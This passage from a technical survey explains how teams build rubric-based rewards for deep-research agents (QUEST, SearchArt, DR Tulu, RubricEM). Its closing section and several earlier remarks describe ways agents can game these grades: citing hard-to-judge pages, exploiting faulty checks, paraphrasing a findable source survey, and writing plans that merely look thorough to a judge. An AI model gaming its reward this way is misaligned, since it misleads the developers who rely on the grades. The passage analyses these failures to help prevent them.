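When MiniMax selects trajectories from teacher models, it switches to a rubric judge for report-style requests. For other work that a program can't check, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes collecting several candidates, comparing them in pairs on both the process and the finished product, and then applying a rubric. A judge is probably safer for selecting trajectories than as a reward, because the teacher isn't trained on the verdicts and so can't gradually learn what the judge overrates. The student will still copy any flaws in the trajectories the judge accepts.

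### A tree of criteria instead of one answer

In QUEST, Xie and colleagues keep the backwards method but store a test instead of an answer. They start with popular search terms from Google Trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the web for material about them, turns it into conditions a program can check, and arranges the conditions in a tree. Further models refine and check the tree. Claude then writes a request from it, and GPT-5 writes a Python program that scores responses.

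An invented request might read:

> Recommend two schools that teach film directing and whose founders each directed only one feature film. For each, give the year it opened and the current annual fee, with a source for the fee.

The tree has a branch for each school, and each branch ends in five checks, called leaves:

1. The school teaches directing.
2. Its founder directed exactly one feature film.
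3. The opening year is correct.
4. The fee is correct.
5. The cited page supports the fee.

Each leaf scores 1 or 0. The leaf scores determine each branch's score, and the branch scores determine the root's. An agent might get everything right about the Orsk Film School but give the wrong fee for the second school, failing the last two checks there. If the program takes plain averages, the branches score 1 and 0.6, and the root scores 0.8. Any pair of schools that pass the checks is acceptable, so the builder doesn't have to list every valid school. DeepSeek's trip-planning checker works on the same principle, but its conditions refer to a small database rather than the open web.

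The reward in reinforcement learning also depends on the citations:

$$R = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,f\,s$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score and $f$ is the share of citations that support their claims, among those the checker can judge. Suppose the response about film schools cites six pages. Two support their claims, two don't, and the checker can't judge the other two, so $f = 2/4 = 0.5$. With $s = 0.8$, the reward is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.70$.

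The reward would be 0.80 with perfect citations and 0.60 with none. Because $f$ multiplies $s$, good citations add nothing to the reward if the response fails the task. Citations have a modest effect on the reward. A response with $s = 0.8$ and no valid citations gets the same 0.60 as one with $s = 0.6$ and perfect citations. Pages that the checker can't judge don't lower $f$, which gives the agent a slight incentive to cite pages that are hard to open.

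Xie and colleagues generated 17,000 tasks with checkable conditions, of which 5,934 survived the filters. They used 5,070 for fine-tuning and 864 for reinforcement learning. Of 3,000 open-ended tasks, 2,227 survived, with 1,958 used for fine-tuning and 269 for reinforcement learning. Scoring a response with a stored test takes far longer than checking it against a stored name. It took about four minutes on average and up to 30. At the average rate, the 256,000 graded attempts in Search-R1's small run would need about 17,000 hours of grading. Xie and colleagues run many evaluations in parallel while the agent continues to work, which reduces waiting time but not computation.

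The tests are also hard for people to check. A task can have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of scoring code, and inspecting one takes over an hour. In an early sample of 50 scoring programs, two didn't run and six had errors, such as requirements that weren't in the task. In a later audit of 100 fine-tuning tasks with checkable conditions, 97% of the scoring programs matched their tasks. The team credits this improvement to keeping only tasks that the teacher had solved.

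However, the audit didn't cover the 864 tasks for reinforcement learning, which are the ones the teacher never solved, even after seeing which criteria it had missed. Keeping failed tasks also keeps those that failed because their tests were faulty, so faulty tests are probably more common in this group. Partial credit limits the damage, because one bad criterion affects only its own branch, whereas a wrong answer key makes the whole grade wrong.

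### Reports that all get the same grade

For open-ended tasks, the tree's main branches are always the four headings from DeepResearch Bench, and the criteria beneath them are specific to each request. A model generates the weights three times, and the team averages the results. The score is the ratio described earlier, which compares the agent's report with a reference report.

Xie and colleagues settled on this after the two failures described earlier, in which too many reports got the same grade. GRPO can't learn from identical grades. The win-or-lose grades were also useless for choosing trajectories to imitate, because the agent lost nearly every comparison.

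The ratio avoids this, but its useful range is narrow, so the team maps that range to five reward levels. The last column shows the score the agent's report needs if the reference scores 0.80.

| Ratio | Rubric score in the reward | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 or more | 1 | 0.80 or more |
| 0.475 to 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| 0.450 to 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| 0.425 to 0.450 | 0.25 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
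| Below 0.425 | 0 | Below 0.59 |

Small fluctuations within a level now have no effect, but a ratio of 0.476 earns 50% more than one of 0.474. A report much better than the reference earns no more for its content than one that equals it. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the references, the agent has little incentive to write better reports than that model did.

The team also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. They used rubric scores to pick the better report in each pair. Training was unstable, the model overfitted, and the reports hardly improved. Xie and colleagues suspect that long reports differ in too many ways for one comparison to be reliable, and that a small difference in score may mean nothing. The method makes this worse because it labels a pair the same way whether the scores differ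 by 0.02 or 0.60.

In another experiment, the team trained a model to predict what was wrong with an answer, taking the correct diagnosis from the rubric. This helped only slightly. The team thinks the model could learn to spot only superficial mistakes because it had no access to the evidence.

### Working backwards from a finished document

A builder can also start from an existing report. Huawei's *SearchArt* collected English-language surveys and research reviews published since 2020, favouring those that were peer-reviewed or highly cited. Chinese reports often lack such records, so it used a model to judge their depth, structure and evidence.

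A second model reads each document and writes a request that the document would answer. For a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (giving a language model retrieved text to work from), it might write a request for a systematic analysis of the main methods, how researchers test them, their practical limits and directions for future work. The request must not name the document or its authors, or simply ask for a summary. The document's publication date is the cutoff, so the agent doesn't include findings the writer couldn't have known about.

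An existing survey gives the builder a good response with little extra work. ResearchRubrics required about 28 hours of human work for each request, while a survey may contain months of work that experts have already done. But the survey is only one good response. Another expert could cover the same field with different studies and reach different conclusions, whereas *The Salt Ledger* is the only correct answer to its question.

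Tasks without a single answer are also harder to grade. *SearchArt*'s general reward compares the response with the stored answer, using fixed rules first and a judge when the rules can't decide. This suits names and numbers, but the fixed rules will seldom settle whether two long reports agree. The paper's cleaning rules also cap the length of stored answers, for example at 1,000 tokens. A full survey would exceed that, so these tasks presumably go through separate checks.

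An agent may also be able to take a shortcut, because the survey is probably still online and may turn up in a search for the subject plus the word "survey". A user might be happy with that result, but the agent would get little practice at combining sources. In LiteResearcher, Qu and colleagues delete the page behind each question from their stored collection. A builder who trains on the live web would have to block the original and every copy.

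The topics also reflect what experts write surveys about. Artificial intelligence and data make up 40% of these tasks, communications technology 14% and basic research 11%. A finished document is much less likely to exist for a question such as whether to replace two monitors with one.

### Starting from existing questions

For everyday requests, the Huawei team had a model imitate questions from its online agent, as described earlier. The annotators who chose the examples also required that the user had been satisfied with the answer, and dropped highly subjective questions that no evidence could settle. Annotators then removed generated questions that sounded artificial, and a strong model tried the rest. The team discarded a question if a single straightforward search found the evidence or if repeated attempts gave inconsistent answers.

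The consistency rule removes broken questions, but it can also remove questions that call for judgement. Suppose an agent recommends replacing the two monitors in half of its attempts and keeping them in the other half, with good reasons each time. Four attempts would all agree only one time in eight. Choosing questions whose users were satisfied favours requests that the existing agent already handles well. Both rules make the data cleaner but shift it back towards questions with one answer.

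The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, describes a method that keeps a question's structure and changes its subject. (Xu and colleagues' SAGE is a separate project.) The team collects questions from open datasets and the web, and breaks each into its inputs, constraints and required output. It then searches for facts about a recent topic and uses them to write a new question with the same structure.

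For example, someone might ask which phone released this spring for under 500 euros has the longest battery life. Answering this requires filtering by date and price, then ranking by one property. The same structure with new facts could produce the question "Which ferry route that opened this year with fares under 50 euros has the longest crossing?" The new question has a checkable answer and still requires filtering and ranking.

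The team requires questions that ask for a list to have a limited set of candidates, so that a reviewer can confirm the list is complete. This is possible for the films at one festival that were based on novels, but not for every novel with a film set on an island. A review model checks that each item belongs and that none is missing. This extends backwards building to lists, rankings and comparisons, but not to preferences. Someone who asks about phones may also care about size and appearance, which the new question can't include unless the builder turns them into measurable conditions.

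### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues dispense with stored answers altogether in DR Tulu's reinforcement learning. They took about 5,000 requests from Search Arena and OpenScholar, a source of scientific questions, and another 4,000 from a third dataset. The Search Arena and OpenScholar requests came from real users, and a model had filtered them for quality. The rubrics then develop as the agent does:

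1. Before training, a program searches the web for each request, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout. (The third dataset came with its own initial criteria.)
2. At each training step, the agent writes several responses. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds criteria that reward useful discoveries or penalize faults, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.
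3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the responses against the criteria.
4. The program drops any added criterion on which all the responses scored the same, ranks the rest by how much the scores vary, and keeps those at the top.

If four of eight responses mention a relevant law, the standard deviation for that criterion is 0.5. It falls to about 0.33 if only one does, and to zero if all or none do. The rubric therefore keeps testing what the agent does only some of the time, much as other teams reselect questions of intermediate difficulty.

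Ranking criteria by how much their scores vary has two weaknesses. If all eight responses miss an important study, the criterion about that study is dropped unless it was in the initial list. A vague criterion that the judge scores almost at random can also rank at the top, because its scores can vary as much as those of a criterion that separates good reports from bad.

Better rubrics improved scores by a fairly small amount. In an experiment with fixed criteria, the team trained for 500 steps from a model that averaged 54.7 on the four long-form tests. A single general rubric for every request raised this to 54.8, criteria written from a model's memory to 55.6, and criteria based on a search to 56.7. Nearly all of that last gain came from ScholarQA, the test most like the scientific questions used in these runs. In a longer comparison, evolving rubrics beat fixed search-based ones by up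 to two points, and the gap widened as training continued.

The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on the 16 GPUs the team normally used, whereas fine-tuning had taken 136 GPU hours. Writing the criteria and judging with them doesn't require a particularly strong model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both, 1,000 training steps added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

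Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, apply changing rubrics to the research process as well as the final report. Their agent works in four stages (planning, research, review and answering), and the judge writes criteria for each. The credit for stage $k$ is

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

where $R_k$ is the judge's score for that stage and the weights $\lambda_{k,j}$ determine how much credit it gets for later ones. A good plan can thus earn credit for the research it made possible. TRACE also gives credit for intermediate steps, but it needs a short stored answer, and this method doesn't.

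RubricEM's judge scores all four stages of an attempt in one call, whereas DR Tulu's judge scores each criterion separately. RubricEM estimates that using one call makes judging 60–70% cheaper. Scoring every stage gave better average results than scoring only the answer, but it also gives the agent more ways to earn a high score without doing good research, for example by writing a plan that could look thorough to the judge but not help the research.

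### How agents can game the grade

The four approaches differ in what the builder still knows before the agent makes its first attempt.

| Approach | Known in advance | Main cost | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Answers to some tasks, criteria for others | Writing rubrics and running a judge | Write open-ended responses to suit the judge |
| Rubric trees | Conditions that a response must meet | Building long tests and running them | Exploit a faulty check, or cite only safe claims |
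| Finished documents | One good response | Comparing long texts | Find the document and paraphrase it |
| Evolving rubrics | Initial criteria only | Writing and applying new criteria throughout training | Exploit a fault until a new criterion penalizes it |

Rubric trees seem to leave the least room for gaming because each check is narrow. Xie and colleagues compared 110 verdicts from their scoring programs with human ones, and 108 agreed. In both errors, the program accepted a wrong answer, which is more harmful in training than rejecting a correct one, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

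Their grades for reports depend more on the judge. The team had two models each rank the same three reports on 45 tasks. The rankings were identical on 28 tasks, and most of the differences came where the scores were close. This test can't detect a bias that both judges share, so rankings by human readers are better evidence. Four annotators ranked reports from four agents without knowing which agent had written them. QUEST's average rank was 2.29, compared with 3.79 for Tongyi DeepResearch, where 1 is best. QUEST had evidently learned more than how to get high grades from its judge, although its newer base model may account for some of the difference.

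When Shao and colleagues trained models with evolving rubrics, the model with the highest reward in training wasn't always the best on outside tests. They suspect that some models had adapted to the training judge's preferences. New criteria can counter this only if the model that writes them detects the problem.

*SearchArt* uses a separate auditor to look for attempts that have fooled the judge. After each experiment, it adds newly discovered tricks to the auditor's instructions. It accepts the revised auditor only if it catches at least 95% of known cheating cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean ones, among other conditions. If 2% of attempts were cheating and the auditor performed exactly at those limits, only about 28% of the attempts it flagged would be real cases, so someone would still have to check them before changing the reward.
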